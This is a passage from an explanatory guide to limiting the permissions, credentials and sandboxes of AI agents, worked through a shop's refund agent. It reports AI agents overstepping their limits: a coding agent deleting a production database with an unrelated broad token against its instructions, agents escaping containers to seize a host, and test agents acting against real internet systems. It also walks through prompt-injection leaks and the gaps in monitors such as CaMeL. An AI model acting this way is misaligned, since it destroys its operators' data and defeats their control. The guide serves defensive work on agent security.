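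To estimate the reachable surface, the shop lists the agent's data, credentials, actions and destinations. Suppose the order database holds the names, addresses and purchases of 400,000 customers. The agent has two credentials, one for that database and one for the payment system. It can read, refund and reply, and its destinations include customers' inboxes, the payment network and the company that runs the model. The list has to cover everything the credentials open, even if the agent isn't meant to use it, so if the database login also opens supplier contracts, they go on the list.

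It also has to include whatever can act through the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at launch. In their example, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. A review of that tool alone would have found little risk. The refund agent has a similar weakness because strangers write the messages it reads.

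To work out the blast radius, the shop goes through the inventory and crosses off only what an enforced control prevents. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at one $100 refund a second the agent could pay out $8.64 million. An instruction to stay under $20,000 doesn't reduce that figure, because the agent might not follow it. A $20,000 daily cap in the payment system does. The $8.64 million assumes that the shop has enough refundable orders, or that the payment system will refund the same order repeatedly. A small shop might run out of orders first, but it should check this before relying on it.

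The payment cap does not protect the 400,000 customer records. Money and data therefore need separate entries. If a deployer combines them into one risk score, a small payment limit can easily mask a large data exposure.

The most an agent can do depends on how long it can run before somebody independent has to make a decision. If r is the number of actions per second, s the largest amount per action and T the time in seconds until that decision, an uncapped agent can spend up to r × s × T. From 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday is 63 hours, or 226,800 seconds, so if nobody is in, the refund agent could pay out $22.68 million at $100 a second.

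With the $20,000 daily cap, the possible loss is much smaller, but it can still reach $80,000 because the cap renews at midnight and the weekend touches four calendar days. A daily cap limits how fast the shop loses money, but the total keeps growing until a person checks. To hold the total at $20,000, the shop can require a manager to review each day's refunds before the payment system releases the next day's allowance. Customers who write on Saturday then wait until Monday, unless the shop pays someone to review refunds at weekends.

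These figures are upper bounds, and the agent will probably never come near them. The managers can use them without knowing how likely the agent is to misbehave, which benchmarks can't measure for a particular deployment. They only have to decide whether the shop could survive the worst case. But they are relying on a complete inventory, because a forgotten credential makes all three figures too low.

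### Sorting the actions

The shop can't tell from the totals which actions to restrict, so it has to assess each one. The Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to estimate for an agent. Impact has two parts worth assessing separately: how many people or systems one action affects, and how quickly the agent can repeat it. The shop might classify the refund agent's actions as follows.

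| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Speed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for staff | Yes, staff can discard it | One customer | Harmless at any speed | Allow |
| Refund up to $100 | Sometimes, if the customer pays it back | One payment | One a second | Allow under the daily cap |
| Read the order in an open request | No, once a copy has left | One customer | As fast as requests arrive | Allow, without card details |
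| Search all orders | No, once a copy has left | 400,000 customers | Possibly minutes | Block |
| Raise the agent's own cap | The cap yes, the payments perhaps not | Every later refund | Immediate | Block |

Reading is the action whose risks people most often misjudge. It can expose customer data, yet many companies grant read access freely because reading changes nothing in the database. When an agent reads an order, the customer's address becomes part of the agent's working text, which the model may process on another company's computers. The address may also end up in logs. The agent can then disclose it through any channel it is allowed to use, for example by replying to the wrong person. The shop can ask a customer to return $100, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address.

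OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts responses. Requiring approval before any message goes out controls what the agent sends, but information it has read may still escape by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data an agent can see and the ways information can leave. It also recommends testing capabilities in combination, because access to sensitive data and permission to send messages create a leak only when one agent has both.

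For each consequential action, OpenAI wants the deployer to define an enforced limit, the approval the action requires and a way to recover. If the managers can't identify a way to recover, as when an agent leaks an address, the limit has to prevent the action.

The lowest-risk actions are usually those that only advise a person. The NCSC reached this view while working out which cyber-defence tasks to automate, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. But Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, said proving that a supposedly low-risk action is low-risk still needs research. A deployer's classification is a judgement, and it should change when somebody finds a consequence missing from the table.

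### Scope, red lines and an owner

Once the shop has sorted the actions, it can write down what the agent is for. The NCSC advises organisations to document which activities are in and out of the intended scope, identify red lines the agent must not cross, and state when it should stop and ask. A request outside the scope is usually legitimate work for somebody else, so a customer who wants a different lamp instead of a refund should reach a person. Nobody, including a manager with an urgent request, should be able to make the agent cross a red line.

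Red lines should be few, because each one also blocks the rare case in which crossing it would be right. They also have to be specific enough for a program to check. "Never treat a customer unfairly" is a good principle, but no payment system can apply it. A payment system can enforce a narrower rule, such as "Never pay any account except the one that paid for the order", by refusing every payment that breaks it. Under that rule, an occasional customer who has closed the account she paid from will need help from staff.

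*Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, recommends naming one person to answer for each agent's performance, access, access safeguards and actions. In it, Ciaran Cosgrave, who runs an AI consultancy, adds that organisations must define which decisions an agent may make and who is responsible for them. The shop might choose its head of customer service, who knows what a reasonable refund looks like. Because she also wants the queue to move quickly, somebody in finance should have to agree before she raises the cap.

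All of this fits on one page.

| Line on the sheet | The shop's decision |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Permitted data | The open request, and the order, delivery record and refund history behind it. No card numbers and no other customers' orders |
| Permitted actions | Refund up to $100 to the original payment method, once per order and never more than the customer paid. Draft replies for staff to send |
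| Daily cap | $20,000 in the payment system. The duty manager reviews each day's refunds before the next allowance opens |
| Prohibitions | Paying any other account, editing orders or customer records, exporting data, changing its own limits, permissions or logs |
| Approval triggers | A refund above $100, a second refund on one order, suspected fraud, or any request that the sheet doesn't cover |
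| Alert recipient | The duty manager, or the head of customer service if the duty manager doesn't answer |
| Stop authority | The duty manager or the on-call engineer, either acting alone |

The line about uncovered requests is important because the managers can't foresee everything customers will ask for. The Five Eyes agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve something. An agent that judges which cases are unusual may treat an unusual one as routine. The payment system should therefore apply as many of the triggers as it can, such as the $100 limit and the check for an earlier refund.

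Programs have to enforce the decisions on the sheet. The database has to hide the other orders from the agent, which depends on how the shop issues credentials, and the payment system has to reject prohibited payments. The people named on the sheet also need time to act, but at full speed the agent could use up the day's cap in 200 seconds.

### What should allow the agent to do more

The Five Eyes agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and reducing them after failures. In the first phase, the refund agent could recommend refunds for staff to issue. If the shop handles 150 cases a day and staff find no mistakes in the first 3,000, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the shop would issue roughly one wrong refund a week, of no more than $100, which most shops would accept.

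But the 3,000 cases provide little evidence that the limits work. An agent that recommends sensible refunds never comes near the cap, so a broken cap could go unnoticed. OpenAI ties expansion to evidence that the limits are effective, and getting that evidence takes deliberate tests. On a copy of the payment system, the shop can request refunds worth more than $20,000 and check that the payments stop. It can also put instructions into a customer's message and check whether any money or data moves that shouldn't. Before it lets the agent run widely, the shop should rehearse its response, and OpenAI suggests including an attempted transfer of sensitive data in the drill.

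Under OpenAI's guide, security teams should write down how a change could fail or be abused, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions will need approval before they extend the agent's authority. Someone must approve the extra authority, and the monitoring and recovery arrangements must still be adequate. OpenAI prefers temporary grants to permanent ones. If returns surge after Christmas, for example, the shop can raise the cap to $60,000 for two weeks, after which it reverts automatically.

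Operators can also extend an agent's hours in stages. The NCSC suggests starting experiments during office hours, when more people are around to watch, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. This would delay the refund agent's first 63-hour weekend run until then.

An agent's reach can grow without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads data today may gain the ability to change or send it after an update. The shop should keep any new function disabled until the owner has reviewed it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they accept.

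### Three official positions on the refund agent

The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 recommends limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work. The British NCSC helped write it, and the NCSC's summary, carried by the website New Business, also advises organisations to start small. Read strictly, the guidance rules out an agent that handles customers' personal data and pays out money. The shop could still have an agent suggest refunds from orders with the names and addresses removed, while staff make the payments.

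OpenAI's guide, published in August, sets no such ceiling and has agents take on more as evidence accumulates that the limits hold. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in advice that lets customers use them for more. But its condition is demanding, and a company that tested every limit before each expansion would be more careful than many are now.

Under the NCSC's August advice, agents with more autonomy need stronger controls. An organisation decides how much risk it will accept and adds safeguards where the consequences of failure would exceed that level, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The refund agent is then acceptable if the shop can bear a $20,000 loss and has dealt with the customer records. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

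The ceiling that one agency endorsed in May and the sliding scale it endorsed in August conflict less than they may seem to. The August advice is mainly for organisations building environments where agents will work with significant autonomy, which is already beyond the limit in the May guidance. The May guidance is also not quite as strict as its headline. It describes how to control high-stakes actions, with agreement between several agents as well as approval by a person, which would be unnecessary if everybody kept to low-risk tasks.

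The ceiling is better advice for a company with no security staff, because the company only has to judge whether a task is sensitive. A company that can measure its exposure and test its controls has good reason to use the sliding scale. Both approaches require an honest judgment of which tasks are low-risk. The company can check that judgment using the maximum completed effect, which is the most an agent could complete before the next independent decision. If the company can't identify that effect, it has no grounds for calling the task low-risk.

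### The cost of tight limits

One objection is that an agent with this many restrictions isn't worth having, because each approval puts a person back into work the agent was supposed to take over. OpenAI concedes that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools, though it gives no figures for how often this happens. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Insights Integrated Agents* ranks "shadow IT", meaning software staff use without authorisation, among its highest-priority concerns about agents. If a clerk pastes customers' orders into a chatbot on her own phone, none of the limits on the sheet apply.

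OpenAI's approach is to start with a clearly defined purpose, so the company can limit access without obstructing the job, and to add capabilities as evidence comes in. When a control blocks something, operators should be able to see which limit caused it and what would justify an exception. A clerk who can get an answer in ten minutes has less reason to use her phone instead.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of limit. If the shop's 150 cases a day average $40, it refunds $6,000 on a normal day, less than a third of the cap. The cap causes almost no extra work until a product recall, when somebody has to raise it. Approvals take more work, and how much depends on the threshold. At $100, perhaps one refund in twenty needs a person, or seven or eight a day. At $20, most of them might, and the shop would be paying a lot for an agent that mainly fills in forms for its staff.

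Limits on scope have the greatest drawback, because they remove some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. The objection is partly right here, and no choice of threshold resolves it. The Five Eyes agencies openly accept this loss of flexibility, and want resilience, reversibility and containment to come before efficiency until security practices and standards mature. A shop that disagrees can widen the scope, but it should recalculate the three measures first.

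Another cost is monitoring, which nobody budgets for, according to Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the security company Checkmarx. He told Professional Security that deploying an agent is like "onboarding a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". The shop's review of refunds takes up a manager's time every working day, and the agent has to save enough money to cover that time.

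## Limiting access to data and accounts

The refund agent's one-page sheet allows it to read the order behind an open request, but no other customer's orders. To enforce that limit, the shop has to decide how the agent proves its identity, what each proof gives it access to, and which program checks the proof. The shop can't enforce the limit if it gives the agent a password that opens the whole order database.

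### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose a customer logs in to the shop's website and reports that her $40 lamp arrived cracked. The login system identifies her, and the case system opens a case for her order. The agent starts work under its own identity, an entry in the shop's access system that belongs only to this agent. Britain's NCSC recommends a distinct identity for each agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI would have that identity include details such as the agent's software, the running copy doing the work, and its task and session. An investigator can then tell this agent's refunds from those of a clerk or another agent.

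An identity shows what is running but not why, so the case system creates a task token, a signed record that names the agent, the customer, the case and the purpose. The token alone can't issue a refund. The harness presents it to a credential service, which exchanges it for a credential that lasts a few minutes and covers one action on one resource. Reading an order and refunding it therefore require separate credentials. OpenAI values this exchange because it lets a company refuse a request before the agent reaches the protected system. For example, the service won't issue a credential if staff have already closed the case.

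The payment system then checks the request again. It verifies the signature and the expiry time, compares the order with the one in the credential, and looks for an earlier refund. These checks are needed because something may have changed since the credential service issued the credential; for example, a clerk may have just refunded the lamp.

A short credential lifetime alone gives the shop limited protection. The agent can make a payment every second, so with a credential that permits refunds of up to $100 each for five minutes, it could refund 300 × $100, or $30,000, which exceeds the shop's daily cap. A credential for a single $40 refund on one order limits the loss to $40, even if it lasts all day. A short lifetime helps mainly against theft, because a credential that ends up in a log file will have expired by the time somebody reads the log the next morning.

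### Using a secret without seeing it

Many outside services don't offer credentials this narrow. The shop's payment provider may issue one API key (a long password for programs) that works for every operation until somebody cancels it. An agent that can read the key can use it for another purpose or include it in a reply to a customer.

A broker, sometimes called a proxy, holds the key instead of the agent, so a planted message can't make the agent reveal it. When the agent asks for a $40 refund on the lamp, the broker checks the request against the task, attaches the key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the result without the key.

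Even when the key is hidden from the agent, a broker that forwards every request gives the agent the key's full power while it runs, so the broker also has to check the operation, the order and the amount. Some brokers issue short-lived tokens instead of forwarding requests, but OpenAI warns that these tokens can stay valid after the broker stops issuing new ones.

A broker also collects secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, suffered such an attack in October 2026. The attacker obtained and decrypted stored variables from at most 1.85 per cent of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). These variables often hold database passwords, API keys and cloud credentials, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026).

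One well-guarded store is probably still safer than copies of the key on a dozen laptops, but the shop should keep as few long-lived secrets in it as possible. OpenAI recommends workload identity federation where a service supports it. The service then accepts a signed statement from the platform running the agent, so the shop has no password for that service to store.

### One customer's orders out of 400,000

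Databases commonly grant access to a whole table at a time, and some products grant even broader access. Datta, writing for the database company Prisma, explains that anyone with a connection string for its hosted database can read and write all of it. Customers can't restrict the string to certain tables or make it read-only. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same mistake of granting too much access in a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

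Row-level permissions limit which rows an agent can read by having the database add a condition to every query. When a refund agent requests orders, the database returns only the rows whose customer number matches the one in the agent's credential, even if the agent requests the orders of all 400,000 customers. Another rule can hide the column with card numbers.

The customer number has to come from the customer's login, and the agent must have no way to change it. If the agent supplied the number in its query, it could read everybody's orders by trying one number after another. If the case system took the number from the message, anyone could claim to be somebody else. The agent's database account also must not be exempt from the access rules. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a table's owner is exempt by default.

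If the database has no row-level permissions, the shop can put a small service in front of it. The service has one operation, which fetches the order for the current case, and only the service holds the connection string. A programmer can read all of its code in a few minutes.

At 150 cases a day, an attacker who completely controlled the agent for 30 days could reach the orders of at most 4,500 of the 400,000 customers, or just over 1 per cent. Without row-level permissions, the attacker might get every customer's orders in minutes. The limit of 4,500 holds only if the attacker can't open cases in other people's names.

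Narrow access makes the agent worse at one part of its job, spotting patterns across orders. For example, it can't notice that twenty customers at one address have all reported broken lamps. A bounded tool can count claims per address and pass the agent only a warning, without showing it the other nineteen orders.

### How access outgrows the task

Running an agent under an employee's login is the quickest way to set it up, but it gives the agent all of that employee's access. The head of customer service can see every customer, edit orders and propose a higher cap. An agent using her login can do the same, and the log records its actions under her name. OpenAI therefore advises against treating an agent's identity as an employee's. Letting an agent use a browser that she has left signed in creates the same problem, even if nobody shares a password. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the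 NCSC wants organisations to count authenticated sessions as part of an agent's blast radius, along with API keys and other stored access.

An agent that starts with narrow access can accumulate more. Somebody adds access to supplier contacts during a product recall and to warehouse records at Christmas, each time for a good reason, and nobody removes it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this scope creep, and warn that it can spread between agents. If one agent fully trusts another, whoever takes over the trusted one gains influence over both. The shop can set expiry dates so that forgotten permissions lapse. It can also compare the agent's permissions with what the agent did last month, and withdraw any it didn't use.

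A stale authorisation is a permission that still works after the reason for it has gone. If the database checks the agent's permissions at 9 a.m. and stores the result for eight hours, access that a manager withdraws at 9.05 will continue until 5 p.m. In the agencies' example of a support system that checked permissions only at start-up, the attacker also moves from the support agent to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the agents aren't properly separated.

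Even when permissions are well maintained, an agent can become a confused deputy, as when the patching agent deleted firewall logs for an employee who had no right to order it. Suppose a trainee at the shop may refund up to $20 and asks the agent, which may refund up to $100, to refund $90. A system that checks only the agent's permissions will issue the refund. To prevent this, the system also needs to check the trainee's permissions and allow only what both of them may do. It can do this because the task token names the person who asked.

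Customers have no permission to issue refunds, so a strict check of both parties' permissions would block every refund they request. The shop has to define what a customer may request, such as a refund on her own order, and let the agent carry out only those requests. When one agent passes work to another, the token also has to include the original requester's name. Otherwise, the second agent's system has a record of the trusted agent that sent the request but not of the person who started it.

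### The deletion at PocketOS

In one well-documented case, a coding agent with an over-broad credential deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account of the incident. The agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. It used a token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and said he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. More than 30 hours later, Crane still didn't know whether Railway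 could recover the data.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, at least for the version-control program git. The agent later wrote, when asked for a reason, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the test copy of the system. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Railway has confirmed the main facts about the token. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and that Railway's system carried out the deletion at once. Narrower tokens were available, but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Railway eventually recovered all the data.

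A token restricted to the staging environment would have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume. But Crane wanted to manage domains, possibly in production, where that token wouldn't have worked. Abdelwahab describes project tokens that limit which part of the account a token covers, and he doesn't mention a way to limit which operations it allows, so a production token might have allowed the same deletion. The agent needed a credential that could only change domains. If Railway couldn't issue one, a broker could have held the broad token and offered the agent only the domain operations.

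Railway (2026) has since made volume deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in its dashboard. This protects customers who choose the wrong token, if they notice the deletion within two days. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which issues short-lived tokens for projects that the user selects. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, so he goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

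### Permissions that are dangerous together

Any agent that can read private data and send messages can leak that data, like the agent that summarized customer cases. If it also reads text from strangers, a single planted message can trigger the leak. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of these three abilities the "lethal trifecta".

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the deployer needs another reliable way to check them.

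Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message instructing it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, has no private inbox to read, or can write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Developers can restrict the refund agent in the same three ways.

| Property removed | What the shop would change | What the shop would lose |
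|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads only forms with fixed answers | The free-text complaints it needed an agent for |
| Private data | The agent sees prices and order numbers, but no names or addresses | Most investigations of missing parcels |
| Outside action | Staff send all replies and issue all refunds | Much of the time saved |

Under the shop's sheet, staff send the replies, which is the third option. But the agent issues small refunds itself, and a refund changes something, so on a strict reading the agent still has all three properties. Whether the payment system's rules count as a reliable check is a matter of judgement, because they keep the money from going to a stranger but can't detect an undeserved refund.

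Row-level access also makes the combination less dangerous, which Meta's rule doesn't take into account. The agent sees only the orders of the customer who wrote the message, so if she plants an instruction in it, she can steal little except her own data. Some risk remains because her orders can contain text from other people, such as a courier's note, which could also carry a planted instruction, and other people's private details, such as a gift recipient's address. The agent must also start each case with no memory of earlier ones, or one customer's message could extract another's address.

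Meta lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such changes. It compares an agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but never obeys planted text. If the agent leaks something the copy wouldn't, the planted text caused the leak.

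One of Dongol's agents looks up its user's account number, then reads an email and summarises it for her. If the agent can also fetch web pages, text planted in the email can get it to send the number out in a web address. The monitor can prevent this by withdrawing the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still try to fetch a page, but the monitor refuses the call, and the user still gets her summary. Dongol proves that the attacker learns nothing that the twin wouldn't have revealed if the monitor permanently revokes every tool that planted text could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers only one call and that the secrets don't affect when the model follows the instruction.

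Revoking an agent's tools later isn't enough to protect data it already holds. When Dongol's agent read the email first and lost its sending tool just before it read a secret, it could still leak whatever was already in its memory. Meta's mid-session switch follows the same order, so it is safe only if the agent starts with no sensitive data, including in its notes from earlier work.

The drawback is that an agent that has to answer an email after reading it can no longer do so. Dongol notes that his criterion doesn't measure this loss, and that a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off when a user gives an agent a second task. Clearing the agent's working text before granting new permissions is secure, but the agent loses what it learned from the first task.

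### Tracking where data came from

Dongol's theorem covers only agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. An ordinary agent chooses each step as it goes, so untrusted text can add steps. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents this and also tracks each piece of data through the job.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

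Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a reminder. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, but may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter has tagged the address as coming from the channel, so a policy that requires trusted recipients blocks the email. The policy also blocks the reminder when there is no attack and the address is Bob's.

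Refusals like this are why results for the approach differ so much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted instructions, at comparable task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policy checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 18 of 48 attempts. With the checks off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded.

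Other systems have the same difficulty. TypeGuard, which uses a programming language's type system to control data flow, resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. But it completed only 8 of the 21 tasks with its policies on, and 15 with them off. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. If the refund agent failed as often as CaMeL did in the banking test, about 94 of its 150 daily cases would go to staff. The shop's tasks are simpler and more alike than the benchmark's, so the shop could probably write policies that fit them better.

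Garby and colleagues recover many of the lost tasks by letting the plan endorse a value, that is, mark untrusted data as trusted at a stated point. Their agent, Randori, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Much of this resistance comes from the planning stage, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the user's task would never include. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the defence.

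The tracking can have gaps too. If a program changes a variable only when a secret balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. But CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if it changes, so an unchanged variable stays public. CaMeL also retries failed runs, and each refusal can reveal a little about the data behind it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that its version inherits the labelling gap. Garby and colleagues rule out such labelling errors in their own system with a computer-checked proof, but developers still have to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. *SPA* (2026) similarly criticises CaMeL because its guarantee depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

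CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT builds a model of every path the plan could take and searches them all for violations. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the faulty path and can repair the plan. The shop could use such a check to require that every plan looks for earlier refunds before it pays. The method assumes a loop could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

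None of these systems can judge whether a customer is telling the truth. Under a sensible plan, the refund agent pays if the lamp arrived broken and otherwise asks for a photograph, so the customer's message determines which happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this branch steering, and its system permits it. Randori's two failures were similar. The user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues could block the attack by forbidding endorsement, but then the agent couldn't do the task with an untampered file either. A dishonest customer doesn't need to plant an instruction, because she can claim that the lamp was cracked. Data-flow tracking can stop her from redirecting the payment, but only the shop's refund limits restrict how much she gets.

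## Confining where the agent runs and what it can connect to

Row-level permissions and single-refund credentials protect the shop only in systems that check them. The refund agent also runs on a computer with files, other programs and a network connection, and any of these may give it access to something nobody thought to protect. Running the agent in a sandbox restricts what it can reach from that computer. According to Turner, the NCSC advises organisations always to do this.

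### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can limit which files a program reads and writes, whether it can start or interfere with other programs, which network connections it opens, and how much processor time, memory and disk space it uses. The refund agent might need a temporary folder for photographs of broken lamps, but it doesn't need access to the payroll folder. It also shouldn't be able to stop other programs, since one of them logs its actions.

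Limits on computing resources guard against accidents as well as attacks. If the agent gets stuck and saves the same photograph thousands of times, it can fill the disk and bring down an order system that uses the same disk. In *Network and Resource Isolation in AI Sandboxes*, munamwasi, jubos and masterfung for this reason treat caps on processor, memory and storage as no less important than network rules.

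UK AISI, which tests agents in sandboxes, classifies isolation by tooling, host and network. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model gets and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from taking over the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems. The refund agent only has to read an order, issue a refund and draft a reply. If the harness offers those three operations and no way to run commands, host and network isolation serve mainly as a backup. A coding agent depends heavily on both because it has to run code that nobody has read.

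### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

Engineers usually build a sandbox from a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer. These options differ in how much the agent's environment shares with whatever runs outside it. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files, memory and the network.

A container is a group of programs that the kernel isolates from other programs and gives its own view of the files and the network. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor runs it on a real computer.

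| Arrangement | What it still shares with other work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel, the hardware and often the network | One kernel flaw can expose the whole machine |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the hardware and often the network | It needs more memory and starts more slowly |
| Dedicated hardware | Often the network and supporting services | The company pays for a whole machine, even when it is idle |

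Containers are a common choice because they start almost instantly and use few resources. But most of them rely on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Many of those lines are drivers that a particular machine never uses, but the rest still far exceeds the 200,000 to 300,000 instructions that Anderson considered too many to verify in 1972.

OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that escaped a container and took full control of the host machine, whose kernel still had a publicly known flaw. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines. UK AISI provides a tool for running high-risk tests in virtual machines.

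The NCSC has published a maturity model that organisations can use to rate their compute isolation. Its levels range from running the agent alongside other workloads with no isolation to running it on dedicated hardware, with containers and virtual machines in between. Because an agent might find a weakness in any one barrier, the NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration.

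### Controlling outbound connections

An agent that can't reach a destination can't send customer data there or attack it, unless something else makes the connection on its behalf. A firewall or proxy should check all the agent's traffic from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter or bypass it.

The NCSC advises blocking network access by default where possible and using an allowlist to permit only required connections. The refund agent needs to reach four destinations: the case system, the order service, the broker that forwards refunds, and the company that runs the model. Staff send the replies, so the agent doesn't need a mail server. The firewall blocks all other connections, including those to destinations nobody anticipated.

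A coding agent is harder to plan for, because it may need a documentation site that nobody listed. NVIDIA recommends that a person approve each connection before a sandboxed process opens it, with narrow allowlists to avoid most of these requests. Suppose the agent makes 500 connections in an eight-hour day, 98 per cent of them to the same ten sites. Someone who had to approve every connection would get about one request a minute and would soon approve them without reading them. Putting those ten sites on the allowlist would reduce the requests to ten a day.

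NVIDIA also recommends restricting the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Each lookup sends a message to another computer, and a rule about websites may not cover it.

An allowlist of websites can't separate the harmless uses of a site from the harmful ones. For example, a coding agent may need to download software from a public registry where anybody can publish. A proxy that can tell downloads from uploads can allow downloads and hold uploads until a person approves them. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests such proxies where internet access is necessary and an allowlist doesn't give enough control.

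The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external access, where the organisation hosts the model itself. The refund agent can't reach the highest level while it uses a provider's model, because every step sends text over the internet. Running a model locally would be hard to justify for $40 refunds, but it might suit a company whose agents read unpublished financial results. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

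### Keeping the agent, its services and the model apart

A deployer should keep three parts of an agent system separate: the execution environment, where the agent's commands run; the inference machines, which run the model; and the machines that provide supporting services, such as logs, credentials and software packages.

An agent that breaks out of its environment may be able to alter its own log, collect other agents' credentials or interfere with the model that serves them if these systems share a machine or an open network with it. Separating the systems confines the damage to one part and lets an operator cut the connections between them in an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to restrict an agent's communications with model infrastructure when necessary.

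Supporting services are the hardest part to separate because the agent has to use some of them. An internal package store, for example, accepts requests from the sandbox and fetches software from the internet, so a flaw in the store is also a flaw in the sandbox. Anderson's rule treats any program that can skip the check as part of the security apparatus, so the store has to meet the same standard as the firewall.

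In the summer of 2026, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that agents in their cyber-security tests had acted against real systems. UK AISI had connected its tests to the internet on purpose, Anthropic's were connected by mistake, and OpenAI's were cut off until agents found a way through.

### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI wanted to measure what models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It ran hacking challenges 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Virtual machines separated them from UK AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But UK AISI relied on the models' training to make them leave real people and organisations on the internet alone. It had not instructed them to do so, because earlier models hadn't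 seemed to need that instruction.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35. These proportions don't reliably measure how often each model misbehaves, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort.

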